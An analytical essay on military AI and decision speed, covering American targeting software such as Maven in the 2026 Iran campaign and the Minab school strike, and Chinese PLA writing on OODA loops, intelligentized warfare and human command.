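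The comparison is between the best of six programs and people in general. The experiment was also hard on the people, as Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). His team deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best programs retained. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so its software could process them, which there might not be time to do against an enemy. Ohlund considered none of the six tools ready for operational use.

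Still, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is large, and planners in a real war would meet unfamiliar problems too. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly and well when it is given accurate, prepared data. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of a strike, because generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

Suppose planning takes 19 minutes, checking and approval take 40, and the aircraft need 90 to reach the target, for a total of 149. Software that plans in one minute reduces the total to 131, a saving of only 12 percent, even though planning is 19 times faster. If armed drones are already circling five minutes away and the commander approves within a minute, the same software reduces the total from 25 minutes to seven. The benefit therefore depends on how long the other steps take, and as planning gets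 faster, the time people spend approving the strike becomes a larger share of the total.

In the Army's best-known result, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24 to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. That is a large saving in labour, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war, but it doesn't show that the corps was any faster than the earlier cell.

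The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the AI projects that Hegseth ordered in January, and it has said nothing about their status, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

### Operation Epic Fury

On February 28, 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. By the Pentagon's count, U.S. forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

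CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry describe the tempo as more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if the 2003 rate was close to half of this one, the military could already strike several hundred targets a day in 2003, with older software and many more people. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a measure of how many targets a given staff can process.

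The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total. Manson's book reports that Maven has made 5,000 a day possible. If that is right, Central Command was using about 7 percent of the capacity, and the pace must have depended on other factors, such as the supply of missiles and aircraft and the number of targets worth hitting. Stanley also pointed to munitions, saying the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its stocks.

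In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had gone "from weeks to hours". He did not define either period. A few seconds could be enough to get from a detection to a list of suitable weapons, but hardly enough for a legal review, and certainly not for a missile's flight. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a more modest claim, that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes. All the figures for the campaign's speed come from the military, its contractors or people who have used the software, and outsiders don't have the records to check them.

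Claude's role is even less clear. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on press reports, write that Central Command used it through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. "Generate" could mean that Claude read intelligence reports and proposed sites that nobody had considered. It could also mean that Claude sorted and summarised a list that analysts had been compiling for years, which is a much smaller role. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said only that Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons.

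*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Breaking Defense article, reports usage figures from the Pentagon, which declined to give examples. Use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. On the busiest day, users went through about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. These figures show that military staff relied heavily on the software, but not what they used it for. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's AI to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open dispute over limits on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

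### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

Trump at first blamed Iran, but within two weeks The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that the weapon was a Tomahawk. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials and the journalists who interviewed them, and their accounts agree on the main point.

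The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite images from years before the strike show walls dividing it from the base, separate entrances and a playground. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a program with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry.

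The mistake was in the fix step of the kill chain, which located the target correctly but misidentified it. The later steps worked as intended, and a precise missile hit the coordinates it had been given. In Boyd's terms this was a failure of orientation, and completing the later steps faster could not have corrected it.

If press accounts are correct, haste may have contributed to the Minab school strike. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report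 that the unpublished inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

A slower review might also have failed. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones, had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a current photo. American doctrine includes an optional procedure for this, called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one.

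AI's role is still disputed. Former officials told Semafor that people were to blame for leaving bad data in the system, and an essay in Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true, since a program that draws on a faulty database will recommend faulty targets. There is no public evidence that Claude in particular picked out the school, or that a vision model mistook it for a barracks. The old database entry explains the error without a vision model's mistake.

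The last step of the kill chain, assessing the strike, was slow to finish. The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later it had still given no final account. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the further delay to the need to examine failures that went back years.

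### Who checks a thousand targets?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on September 16. Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions warned that human approval may not guarantee human control, because the software that recommends targets also shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concerns covered both decision-support systems and weapons that choose their own targets.

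Some arithmetic supports them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a cell of 20 people, the size of the one in Scarlet Dragon, handled them all and each person worked one twelve-hour shift, it would have 240 working hours, or a little over 14 minutes of one person's time per target. That time would have to cover everything from confirming the image to estimating civilian harm. Central Command had many more people than this and prepared at least part of its list in advance, so it surely had more time per target. But Maven mainly saves labour, and a headquarters that uses the saving to cut staff, or to strike more targets with the same staff, has less human attention for each target.

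The Pentagon was already short of targeting staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In May, lawmakers cited an Inspector General's finding that the Pentagon had begun shutting down its legally required programme to reduce civilian harm, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

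People may also be less inclined to check a recommendation that is well written. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models can produce articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and a ranking, that people defer to too readily. Stanley is more hopeful, arguing that people and machines both make mistakes but will make fewer if they check each other.

The longest record for testing Stanley's view is from Somalia, where the military first used Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had made strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, especially if operators had switched the early version off, as Manson describes. The software has also changed a great deal since that version.

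Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this would have saved the school depends on what data the software checks. It could have flagged the playground using a recent satellite image or a public map, but with only the old target database it would have wrongly confirmed, in a few seconds, that the building was a naval facility.

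## How did Chinese military writers take up the loop?

Some Chinese officers describe the fall in American strike times since the Gulf War as a shrinking OODA loop. On 18 May 2021, three contributors to PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's official newspaper, wrote that the cycle took about three days in the Gulf in 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. They wrote that drones able to both find and strike a target had made the cycle almost instantaneous by the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, and that war was entering an age of "instant kills".

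### Where the figures come from

The three authors name no source, but two of their numbers match American reports of the time, where the numbers have a narrower meaning.

The 19-minute figure comes from one air strike. Taliban troops and tanks had massed on a ridge where an American air controller could see exactly what they were, and the controller had authority to call in strikes on tanks in that area. The controller measured their position with a laser and sent the coordinates to headquarters, which passed them to a B-52 already flying above the clouds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) uses the strike to illustrate how quick targeting can be when nothing complicates it, but adds that most targeting took much longer.

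The ten minutes started out as a goal. StrategyPage (2001), a military news site, called it the "magic number" because a Scud launcher's crew needs about that long to halt, raise the missile and fire. General John Jumper, then the Air Force's chief of staff, believed the kill chain could be cut to ten minutes or less. In March 2003, when the invasion of Iraq began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) still described this as a goal. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003) reported that during the war, a special team for urgent targets often managed a strike in 20 minutes but usually took closer to an hour.

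An Air Force history, *Increasing Reliance on Space Systems in Combat*, reports average times for identifying and hitting a target from Lieutenant General Brian Arnold, who ran the Air Force's space and missile centre: about a day in 1991, 45 minutes in Afghanistan and 11 minutes in Iraq. The Iraq average gives the Chinese figure of ten minutes some basis. But Arnold's Afghan average is more than twice PLA Daily's 19 minutes, and his figure for 1991 is about a third of its three days. His 11 minutes and StrategyPage's hour can hardly measure the same thing, and neither source explains when the timing began.

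Kosovo is the hardest case to reconcile. More than a dozen NATO countries had a vote on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average, over a hundred times as long as PLA Daily's three hours. The three hours may cover only the time needed to get an approved target to an aircraft, which would leave out approval, the slowest part of the process.

PLA Daily changes the measure again for 2020. A drone that carries its own missile can shoot at a target almost as soon as it finds it, provided the drone is already overhead and somebody has cleared it to fire. The Americans had such drones in Afghanistan, and by early 2003 Predator operators could fire a missile in "near real time", as Air & Space Forces Magazine put it. PLA Daily gives 19 minutes for that war, but the cycle had already fallen to almost nothing by the measure it uses for Nagorno-Karabakh. The smooth decline from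 days to seconds depends on measuring a different thing in each war.

American strikes clearly got faster over those years, whatever the exact figures. But the series tracks a kill chain under good conditions and leaves out the opponent, whom Boyd included. Two other officers, writing on the same page of the newspaper, say the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests in 1999 and kept more than 80 percent of its fighting strength through 78 days of bombing. That figure is a Chinese estimate of something the two sides disputed for years. Still, a three-hour cycle is of little use if the attacker can't find the target.

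The series did more than praise speed. Its headline told readers to be on guard against the new challenges of this kind of war. The series predicted that commanders would decide with incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement, and warned that a force's moments of advantage might pass before anyone could use them.

### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

The PLA has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its theorists have learned mostly from other countries' wars, above all the Gulf War. *Finding the Right Model* (Friedman, 2023), an article in an Air Force journal, says that PLA thinkers began to work out what the Gulf War meant soon afterwards and settled on the word "informatized" in 1999. Informatized warfare is their term for war in which networks and information decide the outcome. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from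 the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, divides combat power into material (tanks, aircraft), energy (fuel, explosives) and information, and treats information as controlling the other two. For example, a tank brigade can do little with its tanks and fuel if it has no orders or targets.

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's name for the next stage of warfare, in which AI and autonomous systems are central. Xi Jinping told the Party congress of October 2017 that the PLA should speed up its "intelligentization", and articles on the subject multiplied. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) reviews 52 of them, published between Xi's speech and December 2020. It was written for CNA, an American research organisation that works largely for the Navy. Few of the articles defined the new term, and the definitions they gave differed.

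The writers were fairly clear, however, about what would change in speed. Informatized warfare sends information faster, while intelligentized warfare is supposed to speed up the whole OODA loop. Suppose a radar picture reaches a headquarters within a second, and the staff then need ten minutes to work out what it shows and what to do. AI could shorten those ten minutes, while better networks can save only part of the one second.

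Some writers expected decision times to fall from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. A nanosecond is too short to send an order even across a desk, since light travels only about 30 centimetres in that time. An undated commentary on Huanqiu, the website of a Party-owned newspaper, argues more sensibly that AI should speed up each of a force's own loops and let a headquarters work on several decisions at once, so that the faster side can control the slower one. This is close to the view of Americans who believe that the fastest loop wins.

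These writings are not necessarily policy. The PLA's highest written guidance is the "strategic guidelines", in which the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, names the main opponent and the form of war to prepare for. There have been at least nine since the 1950s. Regulations and plans follow from them, and textbooks such as *The Science of Military Strategy* explain the thinking. Newspaper articles are not binding, and PLA Daily prints some of its theory articles under a label that means roughly "contending views".

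The guidelines appear to be more cautious than the newspapers. In *The Rise of the Concept of "Intelligentized Warfare" in Chinese Military Thought*, Huang argues that the 2019 guidelines are still meant to prepare for local wars under informatized conditions. Huang says that official strategy changes more slowly than academic writing and that weapons development is uneven. He finds the same gap between the earlier strategic changes of 1985, 1993 and 2004, each of which came only after an external shock. Huang works in a school of economics and management in Wuhan, and the paper is unreviewed and appears on a personal website. However, its argument is consistent with that of Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who concluded that the PLA had no settled official understanding of intelligentized warfare and would probably need one before it could write doctrine.

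Some of the 52 articles are also plainly unreliable. One author, citing unnamed media reports, claimed that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make many Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia had a "zombie gun". But more than a quarter of the articles had authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, and three-quarters appeared in PLA outlets. The articles are good evidence of what officers can argue about in public, but much weaker evidence of what anyone has ordered.

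### The loop in Chinese engineering

Chinese readers of these articles evidently know Boyd's model. In April 2020, PLA Daily ran a piece headlined "When 'OODA' Meets Intelligentization", leaving the four English letters untranslated. That summer, a Chinese aeronautics journal published an article on the future of fighters by Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. It discusses Boyd's theory by name, which itself grew out of work on fighters, and cites his last briefing.

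*Fighters Enter the Era of "Intelligence Is King"* (Zhang, 2020) summarised the argument for the newspaper Global Times. Yang describes three ages of air combat. In "OODA 1.0", manoeuvre mattered most, and the pilot with the more agile aircraft got through the loop first. That age is ending because pilots now mostly fire at opponents they can't see. For example, Turkey fitted F-4s, a 1950s design, with a modern radar that lets them beat the much more agile Su-27 at long range. In "OODA 2.0", information matters most, and a pilot tries to see more while making sure that the opponent sees less. In "OODA 3.0", AI matters most.

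Yang took the middle stage from foreign sources. Its slogan, "information is life", came from F-35 pilots, and Yang cites a 2017 American article called "OODA Loop 2.0". Boyd had wanted agile fighters because agility let a pilot change the situation faster than an opponent could follow. Yang has the same aim but no longer relies on agility to achieve it. Yang's article concerns trends in other countries and, as Zhang points out, does not cover how China's own fighters are developing, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a plan for China's next fighter.

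Engineers have also used the loop to calculate military capability. In *Capability Evolution of Combat System of Systems Based on OODA Loop*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure a whole force's capability and how it changes over time. The usual method scores each part separately and adds up the results in layers, which misses how the parts affect one another. They arranged their indicators in a network that follows the loop, so that a weak radar also lowers the value of the missiles that depend on it. This is useful for comparing designs, though someone has to put a number on judgement.

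In *OODA Ring Theory for Complex Decision-making* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology complain that the traditional theory is coarse about how people understand a situation, runs in only one direction and has only one entry point. These complaints are fair if they are about the circle of four boxes, but much less fair to Boyd's 1995 drawing, which has feedback lines, shortcuts past decision and a crowded box for orientation. To give more weight to understanding and deciding, Bai and colleagues build two AI frameworks and insert them in the loop. In effect, this restores some of what the simple version left out.

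### People in command

Most of the writers in CNA's survey wanted people to stay in charge. Cooperation between humans and machines was one of their most common subjects, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles, and they usually gave the human the leading role. They argued that people must still design and manage the machines, that the purpose of war is to influence other people, and that no machine can match human cunning. One writer considered full autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race".

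Several Chinese military writers drew on Marx and Mao, who held that people are the decisive factor in war. The idea fits the PLA's view of its own history, in which it beat better-equipped opponents. A contributor to PLA Daily (March 2021) also cited Engels for the point that people win battles and guns don't move by themselves.

The doctrine gives little guidance on who should approve a strike. People could be decisive because they choose each target, or because they built the weapons, planned the campaign and set the goal before leaving the rest to the machines. Some of the writers hold the second view, including two who would have humans assign missions and define success, then let the weapons carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment on their own. Other writers in the survey wanted human control at every step of the loop. Both groups believe in human command, but the systems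 they describe would behave very differently in a war.

The same difficulty appears in a March 2021 PLA Daily article by Hao Fei and two co-authors on precision strikes against especially important targets, such as the core of an enemy's command system. They insisted that people must decide whether, when and how to strike because these targets are so sensitive. AI can take over afterwards. But they also imagined a "cloud brain" that would plan attacks by matching targets to weapons, and either show its plan to a commander or act by itself according to rules. They looked forward to weapons that cruise over an area, recognise their targets and attack. A person who releases such a weapon has decided whether to attack, and perhaps what kind of target to look for, but the weapon determines when the strike happens.

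The minority in CNA's survey thought that war would become too fast and complicated for people. Machines now support human decisions, but these writers expected that humans would eventually support the decisions of machines. One of them cited the 2016 Go match in which Google's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and predicted that such systems would take people "out of the loop". Two other writers countered that Go players see the whole board, while a commander has partial and contradictory reports, and that AI of that period coped badly with situations it had not met in training. Their point about unfamiliar situations has lost some force because AI has improved a great deal since 2020, but their point about missing and false information still holds because an enemy will continue to hide information and plant false reports.

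In early 2023, PLA Daily (2023) published a forecast closer to the minority's. Its author thought unmanned warfare was still fairly primitive, but that humans would do far less in the combat loop as it advanced. The author still expected crewed and uncrewed forces working together to remain the most effective combination for a long time. One article is not enough evidence that opinion in the PLA had changed.

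Politics may matter more here than philosophy. Another contributor to the March 2021 page, writing about how to develop new concepts of war, made the Party's absolute leadership of the army a condition for all of them. A Party that insists on controlling the army has an obvious reason not to let machines make decisions. But it might also like a machine that obeys headquarters exactly, especially if it doubts its officers. PLA publications use a stock phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Oddly, none of the 52 articles proposed AI as a remedy, though that use would follow most naturally from the complaint.

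### Striking first

A faster loop may increase the advantage of striking first, and some of the writers in CNA's survey found this attractive. One called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expected AI to strengthen it. Another wrote that autonomous weapons are stealthy and can wait for long periods, so a military could place them near their targets in advance, for instance in the deep sea, and set them all off at a chosen moment, with no approaching fleet for the defender to notice.

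Some writers also thought AI would make wars more likely to start. They reasoned that states would be more willing to risk robots than soldiers, and that a weaker country might believe cheap drones had improved its chances against a stronger one. Others compared the destructive power of AI-enabled weapons to that of nuclear weapons, and expected it to deter states from war in the same way.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike could escalate a conflict. The Chinese writers treated it only as a way to win. The finding covers 52 articles, which the two researchers collected by searching six publications for two phrases, and it doesn't mean that nobody in the PLA thinks about escalation. They mention other PLA writing that emphasises strategic and political stability, and they note that the newer articles, which praise daring and unpredictable operations, seem to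 contradict it. The officers who write about AI may be different people from those who write about controlling a crisis.

The May 2021 article with the cycle figures, published after the survey ended, partly fills the gap. The article warned that AI systems are full of black boxes, that their behaviour is hard to predict and that the risk grows with their autonomy. If unmanned systems fought much of a war against each other, it said, the dangers would be incalculable and hard to control. This warning about losing control of a war concerns machines that behave unexpectedly, but a first strike can escalate a conflict even when every machine works perfectly, because of how the other government responds.

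Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao recommended such strikes further down the same page of PLA Daily. To survive on a battlefield where anything visible gets hit, they advised troops to hide, scatter and attack. The attacks would be long-range, pre-emptive strikes on the enemy's bases, ports, airfields and assembly areas, to deprive the enemy of the means to attack. They counted these strikes as a form of protection and didn't discuss what a country might do after losing its airfields.

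China's official strategy of "active defence" leaves room for this. China claims to use force only to defend its territory and interests, but it may use offensive means to do so. Pollpeter and Kerrigan think the strategy allows for a first strike and possibly for pre-emption, and they worry that it will be dangerous when combined with weapons that favour whoever strikes first. Their worry is reasonable, though it is an inference by American analysts. American officers have admired the same approach. In 2002, Air & Space Forces Magazine praised the American practice of attacking on all sides at once so that an enemy has no time to react.

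### Slowing the opponent

Lu and Liu also used the loop to set a deadline, not to describe a race for faster decisions. They wrote that after an attack, troops should scatter and hide again before the enemy has completed one "OODA loop" in response. If the enemy needs 20 minutes to find them and return fire, the troops must be gone within 19, however long they take to plan their next attack.

The PLA has a much larger theory of this kind. It regards modern war as systems confrontation, a contest between whole networks of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies, rather than between individual ships or divisions. The matching way to win is systems destruction warfare, which means paralysing an opponent by breaking the links and key parts of its military system. Friedman, relying on a study from the RAND Corporation, lists four kinds of target:

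- the flow of information, for example the link between a drone and the headquarters that watches its video
- the essential elements of the system, such as the headquarters itself, a radar or a missile battery
- the operational architecture, which may mean the infrastructure that a force needs in order to deploy and fight
- the system's timing, so that it decides, moves or reacts more slowly

Attacks on the other three kinds usually produce the fourth, which can't itself be bombed. Suppose a Chinese missile launcher needs 30 minutes to stop, fire and drive away, and an American force needs only 20 minutes from spotting it to hitting it, so the launcher is destroyed. If the PLA jams the direct link from the drone, the pictures have to travel by a slower route that adds 15 minutes. The American missile then arrives five minutes after the launcher has left, even though the Chinese crew is no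 faster and the Americans may not have lost any aircraft.

This is what Boyd meant by stretching out the adversary's time, and it gives a weaker side an alternative to matching a stronger one in speed. Friedman argues that the PLA designed systems destruction for use against a force that has better technology than the PLA and depends on it, which currently describes only the United States. A more recent Chinese article on "degradation operations" suggests gradually wearing down the opponent's advantages so that its units and systems can no longer connect properly.

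The ideas about slowing an enemy also appear in more authoritative texts than the ones about AI. *The Science of Military Strategy* recommends striking leadership institutions, command centres and "information hubs". *The Science of Campaigns*, a 2006 textbook, calls information warfare "the foremost mission" of a modern campaign and lists its offensive forms as electronic attack, cyberattack, psychological warfare and physical destruction. These texts are not orders either, but officers study them, and they have remained fairly consistent for years, while newspaper writers were still arguing about what intelligentized warfare was.

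AI makes data a new target. Many of the writers in CNA's survey expected armies to falsify, withhold or corrupt the information that an enemy's software relies on, so that the software responds slowly or produces the wrong conclusion. They call this "cognitive warfare", a category that also includes propaganda and, in a few articles, the use of electrodes. Their best example is an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops took control of six of the drones by electronic means. One writer called it a prototype for "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", although it was an ordinary hijacking of radio-controlled aircraft.

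False data could do particular harm in an American network, where everyone shares the same picture. But deceiving a headquarters can conflict with cutting it off. A staff that has lost all its links can't receive false reports, and one that suspects tampering may go back to telephones and paper maps, which are slow but hard to tamper with. An attacker therefore has to decide which channels to jam and which to leave open for false reports. Chinese writers list such methods more often than they explain how to combine them.

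They are more open about their own side's vulnerabilities. Several in CNA's survey pointed out that AI needs electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack, and that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, performs badly when its data is corrupted. Hao and co-authors want the PLA to find and strike an opponent's "machine brain", but the same article proposes a "cloud brain" for the PLA, which would also need defending.

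### Did the PLA model its forces on Boyd?

Friedman believes the PLA is deliberately trying to build its high-level staffs around the loop so that they can use information faster. In systems confrontation, the PLA groups its forces into five systems: reconnaissance and intelligence, information confrontation, command, firepower strike, and support. Without support, Friedman writes, this grouping "mirrors" Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act.

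Reconnaissance clearly corresponds to observation, command to decision and firepower to action. The fourth pair, information confrontation and orientation, is a poor match because the information confrontation system handles electronic warfare, cyberattacks and similar operations. These disrupt the enemy's orientation, so one's own must happen elsewhere, presumably in the intelligence and command systems. The comparison is therefore weakest at the step Boyd thought most important, and it works only if a fifth system that doesn't fit is left out.

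The evidence that the PLA deliberately built its forces around the loop is that its texts mention Boyd and the loop, as Yang's article and the PLA Daily pages confirm. These mentions show that PLA writers knew the model, but not that the PLA used it to organise its forces. A fire brigade also has lookouts, a control room, crews and a depot, and can be set up without any knowledge of Boyd, because any organisation that must respond to events needs people to find out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out.

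The joint functions in American doctrine include intelligence, information, command and control, and fires, along with movement, protection and sustainment. They match the loop about as well as the Chinese systems do, if one again ignores whatever doesn't fit. Yet Friedman complains that the Americans have failed to organise information warfare around Boyd's model. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the PLA based its five systems on the loop. A PLA text that explained the division into five systems by reference to the loop would be better evidence, but Friedman cites none.

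The Chinese scheme is closer to Boyd in the independence it gives each system than in its list of systems. According to Friedman, each of the large systems has its own means of gathering intelligence, and some have their own weapons, so one can continue to observe and act when it loses touch with the others. Hao and co-authors imagine something similar with AI, in which a single smart weapon runs its own loop while a larger loop runs across the whole battlefield. Boyd also thought of an army as many loops of different lengths, one inside another. Here again, the Chinese writers may have reached the same idea independently, since anyone who expects to lose communications will want units that can manage by themselves.

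The PLA also has a command cycle of its own. In a May 2021 PLA Daily article, Liu Yuanyuan advised commanders to follow four stages: reconnoitre and reflect, study and judge, resolve and plan, check and change. Liu presents the process as a lesson in dialectical materialism and links it to Mao. In a 1936 essay on strategy, forty years before Boyd's first slides on the loop, Mao wrote that correct decisions come from correct judgements, which come from thorough reconnaissance, and that a commander must keep checking the plan against events after the fighting starts. Mao's account includes observation, judgement, decision and feedback, so a Chinese staff college could have arrived at Friedman's four systems from Mao alone.

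Mao's version lacks the competition for time. Boyd's commander, like Mao's, tries to bring a plan into line with reality, but he also tries to make that impossible for his opponent. Chinese writers took the acronym, the phrase about getting inside an opponent's loop, the strike times and the kill chain from the Americans, along with part of the theory of attacking command systems. By Friedman's account, American manuals on command and control warfare from the 1970s to the 1990s profoundly influenced PLA doctrine, and the PLA kept the idea after the Americans had turned towards public opinion and messaging.

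Other ideas are not clearly American or Chinese. The idea of paralysing an enemy instead of destroying it goes back to Sun Tzu, whom Boyd read closely and Chinese officers often quote. Marxist vocabulary can also make an idea look more distinctive than it is. In *Advantage Competition of Air and Space in Artificial Intelligence Era* (2020), Wang, Xiao and Zhang, who work in China's missile industry, analyse AI in war through six "contradictions", a favourite term of Mao's. These include hiding versus finding and understanding versus confusion, and an American planner could use the same pairs, changing only the word "contradictions".

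Chinese writers differ most clearly from Boyd on how freely subordinates may act without asking. In the March 2021 issue, Wang Kai advised commanders to switch quickly between phases or directions of an attack, to do so before the enemy does, to exploit gaps in time and in understanding, and to hide the change behind deception. This advice could have come from one of Boyd's briefings. But Wang also wanted commanders to strengthen centralised control during the switch, so that units wouldn't start fighting separate battles. Friedman sees the same preference throughout the PLA, which keeps its chains of command short partly so that senior officers can control their subordinates in detail. American forces advocate decentralised control but, in Friedman's view, are still built for centralised control themselves.

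Boyd thought this kind of control lengthened the loop. Chinese writers who favor AI think software can shorten it again. If they are right, a battalion that sees an unguarded bridge can report it and receive orders within seconds, but it will still have to wait for orders if the communications link is down.

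## How close is China to the fast command its writers describe?

The PLA's complaint about the "five incapables" dates from 2015, when Chinese military leaders, including Xi Jinping, began to warn that some commanders could not do their jobs (Kania 2025, *Command Confrontation*).

Two of the five failings, in judging a situation and in understanding a superior's intentions, belong to orientation in Boyd's terms. Making decisions and deploying troops correspond to the next two steps, decision and action, and an officer who can't handle surprises can't start the loop again. None of the five concerns observation, so better radars and faster networks would not fix them.

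The PLA first responded with training. It set up more realistic exercises against specialised "blue" forces that play the enemy, and rewrote courses at its National Defense University. PLA commentaries still say the five incapables are not "fully resolved".

Software is another possible remedy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The think tank FPRI (2025) describes AI wargames and war planning as a substitute for the combat experience that Chinese officers lack.

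PLA Daily, by contrast, has published a growing number of articles that explicitly give a human commander the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025 using a keyword search. Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which went from 967 articles to 2,513. But Lim found almost no support for the idea that machines should make up for poor commanders. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and is very unlikely to print that PLA officers need replacing, so this is evidence of the official position and not of what the PLA is building.

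### Wargames, trade shows and chatbots

According to Kania, the PLA has worked on computerised command since 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. The early systems could not share data across the services, so in the 2000s the PLA introduced a common platform to connect them. It has also built a large underground network of fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can't jam from the air.

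China's best-known AI program for command is War Skull, from the National University of Defense Technology. Its second version, from 2020, plays wargames by combining ready-made strategies to suit different opponents. Defense One (2025) reports doubts about its use in real combat, because such programs can behave unpredictably in complicated scenarios. Kania writes that the PLA tries out decision-support programs, reportedly including War Skull, in wargame competitions and then gradually moves them towards operational use.

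Researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College went further and built a "virtual commander". According to the South China Morning Post, it imitates a human commander's experience, personality and flaws, and holds supreme command in large computer wargames that involve every branch of the PLA. The researchers confine it to the laboratory. Their wargames can therefore show what happens when a machine commands without consulting anyone, but not how fast a real headquarters would be if its superiors expected to be consulted.

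Chinese defence companies advertise more practical products. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, the state electronics group CETC displayed a mission system that it described as "learning independently" from combat experience. At the 2024 show, it displayed a command system for joint operations, and the arms maker Norinco showed an "intelligent precision strike system". A start-up called StarSee offers software that matches weapons to targets, as Maven also does.

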